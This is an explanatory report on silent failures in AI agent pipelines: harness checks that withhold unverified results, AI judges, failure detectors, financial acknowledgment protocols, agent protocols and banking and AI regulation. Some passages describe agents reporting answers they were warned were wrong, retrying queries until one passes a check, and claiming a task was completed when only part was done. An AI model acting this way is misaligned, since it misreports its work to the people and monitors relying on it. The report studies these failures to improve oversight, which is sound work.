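The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 when they were warned, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. But like the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings, they usually answered anyway.

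Allowing models to give no number made a much larger difference, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. With SilentGuard, that share was at most 4% for every model.

SilentGuard's low error rate follows partly from its design, because the harness never accepts a count that has failed the check, and the check can detect all six of these faults. The more informative results are that SilentGuard did not reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks and that the warning had so little effect.

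### Why a second model was not enough

Many companies use one AI model to judge the work of another. Dip and colleagues tested four versions of such a judge. The versions differed in whether the judge was given the results of the extra queries, and in whether the harness passed on its verdict as advice or used it to block the count. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| | Verdict is advice | Verdict blocks the count |
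|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra queries, the judge could not distinguish a wrong count from a right one, so giving it the power to block did not help. With the queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault, but when its verdict was only advice, the agent still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Reducing the errors this far required both evidence of the fault and a harness that acted on it.

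The judge also flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs. Runs with a fault took an average of 47 seconds with the judge, 19 with SilentGuard and 9 with no guard. SilentGuard needs no second model, but an agent using it made more attempts and so used almost three times as much text as an unguarded agent.

Withholding the number also worked better than showing it but rejecting it as a final answer. Under the second approach, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of these cases, the agent kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

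### Newer models and real services

The team also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Without a guard, they gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with a fault, and Sol did worst. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3%, but Terra's was still 53.9% and Luna's 63.2%. With SilentGuard, no model's rate exceeded 1.4%.

Sol's result suggests that a warning alone may be enough for some models. But the warning also made Sol more hesitant on fault-free tasks, where its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. When the three models had to run the count check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers were wrong under a fault, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Genentech's policy prevents the team from releasing the logs of these catalog runs, so outsiders cannot check them.

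The team tested the seven open models on nine real services, giving them documentation with one filter name changed. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Before sending each request, the harness compared the filter names in it with the service's published list and rejected any that were not on the list. This comparison alone did just as well as the full SilentGuard, so the count check was not responsible for the gain.

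The agents could recover here because a rejection showed what to correct, as a good processing acknowledgment does. In Li and colleagues' tests, the platform's own rejections identified the faulty field and listed the valid values, while the vendors' rejections indicated only that the input was invalid.

Comparing filter names against a list doesn't catch a wrong value under a correct name. When the documentation for one service gave the wrong date format, every answer was still wrong after the names were compared. SilentGuard as a whole reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

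### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. In the main experiment, the share of correct answers under a fault fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers were probably due to a fault that made the catalog ignore the word "not". This fault rarely affected the agents' own queries, but it broke the harness's checking queries, so the harness withheld correct counts.

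After finishing the program, the team also wrote six new kinds of fault and tested them on the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than in the main experiment. Correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from faults that kept the sums consistent.

For a mix of tasks in which 25% have a fault, the team calculated that SilentGuard would answer 67%, with 3.3% of its answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. In 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would therefore give about 200 fewer wrong answers and 30 fewer correct ones.

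Whether withholding results is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and no answer scores 0. SilentGuard then does better than no guard when λ is larger than the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. This ratio is 14.0/72.3, or about 0.2, for the original faults and 19.9/36.6, or about 0.5, for the new ones. Withholding is therefore worthwhile in both cases if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

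The team also had the harness repair failed counts by recalculating them with a different method. This produced many more correct answers on the original faults. On the new faults, 49 repaired counts were wrong but labelled "verified", so a user would have had even less reason to doubt them.

Sending every request twice works better than SilentGuard when a fault clears quickly. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, this method succeeded in 60.4% of runs where the fault occurred only once, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

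### Other ways to use a check

Warnings can help if the agent has something else to try. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from normal tool results, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the data visible and adds a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. When the researchers removed the list of tools from the note, the gain disappeared.

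In Dip and colleagues' experiment, the same method left 72.2% of answers wrong. Only 3.5% of runs with a fault violated its rules, because an inflated count looks like any other positive number. Panthi and Abdelfattah found a related limit, with the detection rate falling to 46% on faults unlike those their rules covered.

A harness can also check an action before the agent carries it out. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline service agent whose booking software accepted any cancellation without an error, even when the airline's policy did not allow it. They added four "gates", small programs that check a proposed change against the policy and the customer's record and block it if it breaks a rule. With the gates, the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. They repeated the test with new random seeds and got almost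 the same gain.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the gate for cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a request. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so a company has to measure each gate's accuracy separately. The gates also allow the action if their own code crashes, so that a bug doesn't block customers. But a broken gate would then go unnoticed unless someone read the error log or tested the gate with a forbidden request.

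### Exact checks in loan and claims decisions

Deciding a loan application or insurance claim takes several steps, and only some of them have an exact check. None of these teams tested such decisions, but the same reasoning applies.

| Step | Property to check |
|---|---|
| Paying out a loan | Payout plus deducted fees equals the amount of the loan |
| Setting the repayments | Repayments of principal add up to the loan |
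| Finding a patient's earlier claims | Claims before a chosen date plus claims on or after it equal all claims |
| Settling a claim | Insurer's payment, patient's share, agreed discount and refused amount add up to the bill |
| Applying an eligibility rule | The policy was active on the day of treatment |
| Scoring an applicant | A large change in income changes the score |
| Predicting repayment or judging medical need | No exact property |

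Suppose a hospital bills $1,000. The insurer pays $560, the patient owes $140 and the agreed discount is $300, which add up to $1,000. If the software drops a $200 item while reading the bill, it may produce amounts that add up to $800 instead. To catch this, the insurer has to compare their sum with the total the hospital sent, not with a total its own software calculated from the items it read.

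Eligibility rules suit gates like those in the airline experiment, because a program can apply them to dates and amounts in the record. But if the record is wrong, for example about the policy's start date, the gate will consistently enforce the wrong result.

Changing the income is a version of another SilentGuard check, which changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes. A lender could score the same application with an income of $20,000 and then $200,000. If the score stays the same, the model may not have received the income figure. But some models stop adding points above a certain income, or give income little weight. An unchanged score is therefore a reason for a person to look at the application, but doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

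Lenders and insurers have to use later outcomes, reviews of sample cases or seeded tests to check judgments about whether a borrower will repay or a patient needs a scan, because no equation can settle them. The exact checks only make it more likely that these judgments are based on the right data.

Withholding a result also creates work for the next stage. If a claims system can't determine whether a policy was active, it should send the case to a person instead of recording the answer as "no". The insurer needs enough staff for these cases, because a fault in a shared database could send a whole day's claims to staff at once.

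### Why failure detectors can look better than they are

Where no exact check exists, a company might train or calibrate a detector to recognize failed runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, preprint, October 2026) shows that simple shortcuts can explain much of these detectors' reported performance.

Some detectors try to identify the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of customer service tasks, a rule that always picked the last step, without reading the run, matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. This was largely because most of the failed agents had given up, so no single action had caused the failure, and the labels marked the point where the agent stopped. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than guessing.

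Other detectors judge whether the run failed at all. A common measure of their quality is the chance that they score a random failed run higher than a random successful one; guessing would get 0.5. Counting the steps in a run reached 0.716. A detector that reads the agent's internal calculations reached 0.787, only 0.071 more than counting steps. An AI judge that read the transcripts reached 0.433 and called 99% of the runs failures.

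Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a detector beats the best rule that ignores the content. On one benchmark, six of ten published results for naming the faulty step clearly beat that rule.

Even a useful detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really failed. If a share π of all runs fail, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *a*(1 − π))

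where *r* is the share of failed runs that the detector flags and *a* is the share of successful runs that it flags by mistake. For one of the paper's detectors, *r* was 63.2% and *a* was 10%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87%, as in the test data | About 5,500 | 130 | 98% |
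| 5% | 316 | 950 | 25% |
| 1% | 63 | 990 | 6% |

If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, a harness that withheld every flagged result would withhold 63 bad results and 990 good ones, and would miss the other 37 bad ones. SilentGuard therefore withholds a result only when the failed check is exact or has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%. When any other check fails, it only gives a warning. No learned check met that limit in the experiments, so the team never tested whether 1% is strict enough. At the same failure rate, and with *r* still at 63.2%, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate would withhold 99 good results for every 63 bad ones.

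Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for people to review. They also warn that a company could use it to discard failed runs quietly, so they recommend keeping its alerts in the audit record.

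## Order and payment messages that every party must answer

Most of the data services that Dip and colleagues tested could ignore part of a request and still return a success code, because no common rule required them to report what they had done with the request. Brokers and banks have such rules. A broker that receives an order for 10,000 shares must report whether it has accepted the order, then report each trade and how many shares remain to be traded. Newer protocols for AI agents include some of the same signals but leave out several that matter for silent failures.

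### How FIX detects a lost message

FIX (Financial Information eXchange) is a standard for messages between investors, brokers and exchanges. Its session layer delivers messages completely and in order, and its application layer covers business content such as orders and trades.

The session layer assumes normal delivery and looks for gaps, according to the FIX Trading Community (2020), the industry body that maintains the standard. The layer does not acknowledge each message. Each side numbers its messages from 1, and the receiver tracks the next number due. If the second of five messages goes missing, the receiver detects the gap when number 3 arrives. It sends a resend request for number 2 and waits for it before processing the others.

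When either side has nothing to send, it must still send a heartbeat within an agreed interval. Heartbeats are numbered in the same sequence as orders, so if the last order of the day goes missing, the next heartbeat reveals the gap. With a 30-second interval, that would take about 30 seconds at most.

If no message arrives during the interval, the waiting side sends a test request with a code, and the other side must return a heartbeat with the same code. If no answer comes, the waiting side disconnects. According to the specification, a faulty system may keep sending ordinary heartbeats. Some virtual machines in Azure did this. A reply to a test request is better evidence that the system is working, but it doesn't show that orders are reaching the exchange.

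A sender that receives a resend request can decide not to repeat an old order, because the price may have moved. It must then send a "gap fill" message that gives the numbers of the messages it is skipping, so the receiver can tell a deliberate omission from another loss.

### One order for 10,000 shares

The session layer shows only that a message reached the other firm's FIX software. To learn what happened to the order, the customer needs execution reports from the broker. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* gives this example.

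| Broker's report | Status | Shares traded | Shares left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order accepted | New | 0 | 10,000 |
| Trade of 2,000 | Partially filled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Trade of 1,000 | Partially filled | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Trade of 7,000 | Filled | 10,000 | 0 |

A salesperson may accept an order that a trader or the exchange later rejects. The broker then sends a second report with the status "rejected".

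While an order is active, the shares traded and the shares left must add up to the size of the order, according to the FIX Trading Community (2023). The customer's software can check this on every report. It can also use the running totals to detect a missing report. If the customer never processes the 1,000-share trade, its own total after the last trade is 9,000, but the broker's report shows 10,000.

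Cancel requests have their own acknowledgments. The status "pending cancel" confirms only that the broker has received the request, and the order can still fill while the request is pending. If it does, the broker rejects the request as too late. A trader who took "pending cancel" to mean "canceled" and placed a replacement order could buy the shares twice.

Even a "filled" status is provisional, because a broker can later correct or cancel a trade it reported by mistake. Execution reports do not replace the end-of-day confirmation. A customer who doesn't recognize a trade can reject the report with a "don't know trade" message, but customers don't have to send a message accepting a report, so the broker may never learn whether the customer's other systems used it. At Knight, the exchanges reported the trades correctly, but the reports never reached the router.

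### One payment to a supplier

Suppose a company in Chicago owes €20,000 to a supplier in Portugal. Its bank sends a payment instruction through Swift, a network that carries messages between banks. The message follows ISO 20022, a data standard that became mandatory for cross-border payment instructions on November 22, 2025, according to The Paypers' *Global finance completes ISO 20022 shift for cross-border payments*. The instruction may pass through another bank, but it keeps the same tracking code.

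ISO 20022 has a separate message for reporting a payment's status. Its codes include:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RJCT | A bank has rejected the payment |
| ACSP | The bank has accepted the payment, and settlement is in progress |
| ACSC | Settlement on the payer's account is complete |
| ACCC | Settlement on the payee's account is complete |

Only the status code ACCC means that the money has reached the supplier's account. Software that treated ACSC as the final status would close the case too early.

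Since November 2020, Swift has required banks to report the outcome of the customer payments they receive. Under Swift's *Universal confirmations*, a bank must confirm at least 80% of each week's payments within two business days of the settlement date. Swift also specifies that the confirmation should include the amount, the currency and the time of the credit or rejection. The company's bank can therefore see if less than €20,000 arrived.

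A bank that falls below 80% gets an orange rating, which turns red after 12 weeks. The bank can then no longer search for its outgoing payments in Swift's free tracking tool. Other banks can see its score.

These terms leave room for silent failures. A bank that receives 1,000 payments a week can leave 200 unconfirmed and still have a green rating. Payments that have gone wrong are probably more likely than others to be among the 200. "On hold" also counts as a confirmation, as does passing the payment to a bank outside Swift, so a supplier could wait weeks for money while the bank met its target.

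Swift does not appear to publish how many banks meet the target, but it does publish payment speeds. About 75% of payments reach the receiving bank within ten minutes, according to Treasury Today, and 90% within an hour, according to FF News' *Swift Cross-Border Payment Processing Speed Stretches Further Ahead of G20 Target*. The money often takes longer to reach the customer. In another set of Swift figures, reported by FF News, only 60% of wholesale payments reached customers' accounts within an hour. The delays came from regulatory controls, batch processing and limited opening hours.

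Swift (2025) calls this final step the "last mile" and attributes much of the difference in speed between countries to it. An acknowledgment sent when the payment reaches the receiving bank would miss these delays. PYMNTS's *FSB ‘Unlikely’ to Make 2027 X-Border Payment Deadline* reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, said satisfactory improvements worldwide were unlikely by 2027, the deadline for the G20's speed targets. None of these figures shows whether the confirmation rule made payments more reliable.

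Even ACCC is the receiving bank's own report. The supplier can provide independent evidence by checking its account. This check matters most when a fraudster has sent the company an invoice with a different account number. The bank then credits the fraudster's account, and its confirmation is correct, but the supplier remains unpaid.

### The EU rule on algorithmic trading

The FIX standard and Swift's rule mainly cover messages between firms. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also covers what an investment firm must do internally when it trades by algorithm.

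Article 16, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires both the trader in charge and a risk control function to monitor the firm's algorithmic trading in real time. The monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must have a process for acting on them as soon as possible. The firm must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

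Under Article 12, the firm needs a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every trading venue. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that staff can cancel orders selectively. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades. A faulty program that is still running may send new orders after the old ones are cancelled, so staff have to stop the program too.

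Under Article 17, the firm must reconcile its own trading logs with the orders and risk exposures reported by exchanges, brokers, clearing firms and other partners. It must do this in real time if they provide the information in real time. This is the strongest of the three duties against a silent failure, because a fault in the firm's own software will not usually change the exchange's records. Reconciliation can still miss a fault that affects both sets of records, such as when the firm sends an order for the wrong amount and the exchange fills it correctly.

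The five-second limit applies to the alert, not to the response. At Citigroup's London desk, the alerts appeared within seconds, but the trader didn't cancel the orders for nearly 14 minutes. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) dates the latest update to the chapter containing these duties to October 23, 2025.

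### Why more replies cannot make both sides certain

A broker cannot be sure that a customer received a report unless the customer replies. The customer cannot be sure that the reply arrived unless the broker answers it. No finite number of replies can make both of them certain. The computer scientist Jim Gray named this the Two Generals problem in 1978.

Two armies are camped on hills with an enemy between them. An army that attacks alone will lose, so the generals have to agree on a time to attack together, using messengers whom the enemy may capture.

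Suppose the two generals had a plan that sometimes led to an attack but guaranteed that neither would ever attack alone. Consider the case in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive. They could then have attacked with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that they had used the fewest possible. They can avoid the contradiction only if both attack without receiving any messages, but then they cannot have agreed on a time.

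The proof rules out certainty but allows a high probability of success. Traders also have an easier problem than the generals because they don't have to act at the same moment. A customer can send an order, wait a limited time and send it again if no answer comes. This is safe because the broker recognizes the repeated order by its identification number.

In the FIX example, the customer resends the order with the same number and marks it as a possible repeat. If the broker already has the order, it reports the order's current status instead of placing another. If it has never seen the number, it accepts the order as new. Repeating a request therefore has no further effect, a property called idempotence.

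An invented example shows why the number is necessary. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 orders, and each order and each reply has an independent 1% chance of getting lost. The broker never receives 1,000 of the orders, and 990 of its replies to the other 99,000 get lost. The customer has 1,990 unanswered orders, and the broker has already accepted about half of them. If the customer repeated all 1,990 as new orders, it would create about 980 duplicates.

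If orders carry identification numbers, the sender can repeat unanswered ones without creating duplicates. About 40 orders would still have no answer after the second attempt, and about one after the third. But if a broken cable causes the losses, every attempt may fail, and a trader may then phone the order in. FIX lets the broker reject the electronic order as a duplicate when it arrives.

The receiver has to store the numbers for long enough. If a payment service deletes them after a day, a repeat on the second day looks like a new payment. The sender must also reuse the original number when it retries. An AI agent that writes a fresh request after each timeout may generate a new number, so the harness should assign the number and keep it. Without such a safeguard, retries can repeat bookings and payments, as they did in Dip and colleagues' tests.

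### The check at the end of a file transfer

Repeating messages safely does not show that the whole process worked. According to Saltzer, Reed and Clark's end-to-end argument, only the applications at the two ends can establish that. Checks between stages may help, but they cannot replace a check at the end.

Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk, divides it into packets and sends them over a network. Computer B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. An error can occur at any step. The disk may return wrong data, the software may copy the data incorrectly, a bit in memory may flip, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash.

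Engineers could check every step separately. Making the network perfectly reliable would remove only one of these threats, so the program would still need to check the finished copy. In Saltzer and colleagues' solution, computer B reads the file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the data changes. It sends the checksum to computer A, which compares it with the original file's checksum. If the two differ, the program copies the file again.

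Checks along the way are still useful. If each packet has a 0.1% chance of getting lost, a file of 1,000 packets arrives intact with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A program that resends the whole file after any loss would need 2.7 attempts on average, and about 22,000 for a file of 10,000 packets. Resending only the lost packets avoids almost all of this work. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat a check between stages as a way to improve performance, and the engineer has to decide how much checking is worth the overhead.

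They also describe a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which programmers relied on the checks between stages. The network checked each packet as it traveled between gateway computers, but not inside them. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million it copied, and every check between gateways still passed. Over time, the fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

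### When the outcome comes late or never

In the file transfer, computer A still has the original, so it can check the copy against it within seconds. A lender has no original to check a credit decision against, and repayment data comes late or, for refused applicants, never. In a benefits system, a person wrongly accused of fraud may never appeal. Lenders and agencies therefore have good reason to collect evidence from every stage, because the harm would continue while they waited for an outcome.

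But the checks between stages are no more conclusive when there is no check at the end. Every stage can confirm that it followed its instructions even when the instructions are wrong, as they were in Michigan. A lender should therefore look for parts of the process that have an early outcome, such as the credit to the borrower's account. The income check from the loan pipeline also becomes an end-to-end check if the lender applies it to the figure used in the final decision, because it then covers every stage since the application form.

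If the decision letter lists the income and debts that the lender used, the applicant may also catch a mistake that the software could not. This works only if the letter arrives and the applicant can get the mistake corrected. Applicants can spot wrong data more easily than a wrong judgment, since the listed figures don't show whether the model weighed them properly.

A lender can also pay to learn some of the missing outcomes. Suppose it lends $2,000 to each of 200 randomly chosen refused applicants. If 25% repay nothing, the lender loses $100,000, before counting interest from the others. The standard error of the measured default rate is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 3 percentage points, so the lender learns the true rate to within roughly 6 points. This could show that the model refuses too many people, but only after the loans have run for long enough. The lender would also have to consider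 the harm to borrowers who can't repay.

When outcomes come late, the lender therefore needs evidence from each stage. This evidence can show that the lender used the right data and followed its rules, but the lender still needs later outcomes or independent reviews of individual cases to learn whether those rules produce good decisions.

### What agent protocols acknowledge

Protocols for AI agents now include their own acknowledgments. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent assign a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records what a user has authorized an agent to buy.

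| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A2A task "completed" | The other agent reported that it had finished | Whether it did all the work, and did it correctly |
| A2A task "rejected" | The other agent declined the task | Whether it had a good reason |
| MCP result without an error flag | The tool did not report an error | Whether the tool applied the whole request |
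| MCP task "working" | The server has a record of an unfinished task | Whether the task is making progress |
| Valid user signature in AP2 | Someone with the user's key approved this exact text | Whether the user read it and the purchase was a good one |

An A2A task also has states for work that has failed, that the client has canceled, or that needs more input or authorization. These are more informative than a single success code, but they lack the quantities in a FIX report. Suppose an agent is asked to check 300 invoices but reads only 200 before reporting "completed". The protocol does not require the agent to report how many invoices it received, processed and left out. With those numbers, the client could check that the invoices processed and left out added up to the number received, and that the number received matched its own count. An agent could still report false numbers, so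 the harness should count the invoices itself.

A2A messages have IDs that the receiving agent can use to detect a repeated message, but the protocol does not require it to. Anyone who programs a client to repeat requests after a timeout therefore needs to know how the receiving agent will treat the repeats.

MCP lets a tool mark its result as an error. In the specification dated November 25, 2025, a missing error flag counts as success. This is convenient for simple tools, but if a tool's author forgot to report an error, a failed call looks the same as a successful one. Sethi and colleagues' experiment with "error" and "ok" statuses showed that this difference affects the model's behavior.

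That version of MCP also introduced tasks, an experimental feature for slow operations. The server immediately returns a task number, which acknowledges receipt, and the client repeatedly checks the status until the task reaches an end state. As with a misleading heartbeat, the client may keep receiving the status "working" after the work has frozen. A time limit would end the wait, and a count of finished items would help the client distinguish a slow task from a frozen one.

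AP2's signed records are called mandates. In the first version, a user who is present approves a cart that lists specific goods and a total price. The merchant has also signed this cart. A user who won't be present can sign an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. A third mandate describes the agent's part in the purchase for the payment network and the bank.

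If an agent or a merchant altered the cart after the user signed it, the user's signature would no longer match, so a matching signature is strong evidence that the cart is unchanged. These signatures can also help settle disputes about who approved what. But a person can sign without reading, as Cigna's doctors did, and someone who steals the user's key can produce a valid signature.

Suppose a user authorizes an agent to buy "comfortable shoes for a wedding" for at most $150. Software can check that a $140 pair is within the limit and that the mandate hasn't expired, but it can't prove from the signature that the shoes are comfortable or suit the wedding. The mandates also remain valid if the shoes never arrive, so the user needs evidence of delivery from another source.

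The gap is wider for a loan. An agent could get a credit score through MCP without an error, pass the application to an underwriting agent through A2A and receive the status "completed". If the score came from the Equifax server with the fixed date, the decision could be wrong even though every message was correct. Attaching the score, the date used to calculate it and the version of the decision rule would let another person or program repeat the decision. A matching result would show that the agent had applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule was fair or the score accurate.

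## What model-risk and AI rules require

None of the main US and EU rules on models, AI and computer incidents requires each stage of a lending pipeline to acknowledge the cases it receives. Several of the US texts are non-binding guidance, and the EU's duties for AI credit scoring don't apply until December 2027.

In an invented case that illustrates the scope of the rules, a woman who earns $4,000 a month applies for a $15,000 loan and uploads her payslips. A generative AI model reads them but finds no income figure, and ordinary software stores the blank as zero. A statistical model then scores her as having no income, and a decision rule declines her application. Another program writes the letter, and every stage reports success.

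### Keeping a record, looking at it and stopping

A log entry showing an income of zero is a record that may help an investigator later, but it helps the applicant only if someone looks at it in time. Even then, that person may let the process continue, as Citigroup's trader did despite 711 warnings. A duty to stop would keep the application from reaching the scoring model until the lender had a valid income figure.

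Rules often use words such as "monitoring" and "controls" that could cover records nobody has to read, like Knight Capital's 97 emails, or a screen that cannot stop a trade, like its risk monitor.

### US guidance on models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, guidance that became the standard framework for managing banks' models. The agencies told banks to verify that a model's input data remained accurate and complete, and to review each model at least once a year. They also warned that connecting a model to other systems needed special attention. A bank that followed the guidance closely would have had a reason to check for missing incomes.

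*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new text treats data quality mainly as part of developing and testing a model. It has no comparable passage on verifying live inputs and sets no minimum frequency for reviews. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and considering what happens when several models rely on the same data.

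The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This leaves out simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". In the loan example, the guidance therefore covers the scoring model, which worked as designed, but not the model that misread the payslips or the software that stored the blank as zero. Comparing scores with repayments would not reveal the error either, because the lender never made the loan.

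The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI and agents remain subject to the general expectations for managing risk at banks.

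The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. It judges risk by the consequences of a failure, not by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

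The framework addresses silent failure more directly than the April guidance does. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the framework warns of systems that keep running while taking inappropriate actions. Its suggested controls include kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a limit. A circuit breaker could help in the loan example if the bank set it to halt decisions when too many incomes were zero.

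The OCC's illustrative scale has four tiers of risk, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). For these uses, examiners may ask whether a human reviewer has the expertise, information, time and authority to reject the system's proposal. Greenberg Traurig notes the OCC's concern that approving cases in high volumes can undermine oversight, as happened with Cigna's batches.

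Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Averages alone could miss a fault like Equifax's. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that a bank should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. After a failure, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the corrections are complete (Legal 500).

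The OCC's framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the language as largely permissive, because it sets out what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, so many nonbank lenders fall outside it.

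### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, unless they only detect fraud. The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. A system in use by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterward.

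Under the Act, most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. A lender that uses the system is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own scoring system is both.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Effect in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring | The log may show an income of zero without marking it as an error |
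| 14, human oversight | Provider | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | A reviewer could override the score after noticing the problem |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Make the system suitably accurate and as resilient as possible to errors and faults | This could justify blocking blank incomes, but the Act doesn't specify such a check |
| 26, use of the system | Lender | Assign trained staff, keep the logs and monitor the system | The lender must suspend use once it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |
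| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life | A rise in zero incomes could show up if the provider receives that data |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report them to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them | A wrongly refused loan may not qualify |

The Act leaves much of the detail to the provider. It lists the minimum contents of a log, and requires two people to confirm a result, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Article 15 mentions errors that arise when a system interacts with other systems, and Article 72 requires providers to analyze interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Neither article specifies how one system should check what it receives from another.

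Deployers generally have to keep logs for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires, and they can meet the monitoring duty by following the EU's existing rules on banks' internal governance.

Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the software failed on payslips at random, 300 wrongly refused loans might not count as a serious incident. But if it failed mainly on payslips in foreign languages, the refusals could amount to discrimination, and the provider might have to report them.

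The high-risk duties may also not apply to the stage that failed. The Act exempts AI that performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A separate tool that only reads payslips could qualify for this exemption.

| Stage in the loan example | 2026 US model guidance | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
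| Generative model reads the payslips | Excluded | Possibly exempt if it is a separate tool |
| Ordinary software stores the blank as zero | Excluded | Covered only if it is part of the scoring system |
| Statistical model scores the applicant | Covered | Covered |
| Rule declines the application | Probably excluded | Covered only if it is part of the scoring system |

### Incident reports under DORA

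The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers their computer systems whether or not those systems use AI, including the software that stored the blank as zero. Firms must have ways to detect anomalies promptly, with alert thresholds and automatic alerts to incident-response staff. A similar duty at Knight would have made someone responsible for acting on the emails.

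A bank must report a major incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the initial one, and a final report a month later. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as how many clients it affects, how long it lasts and its effect on the bank's data. Corrupted income figures could qualify, but poor model outputs based on correct data probably would not.

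These deadlines, like those in the AI Act, start only when someone knows about the incident. A 24-hour limit would not have exposed Starling's screening error any sooner, but it would have helped more in a case like Equifax's.

### Notices to refused applicants

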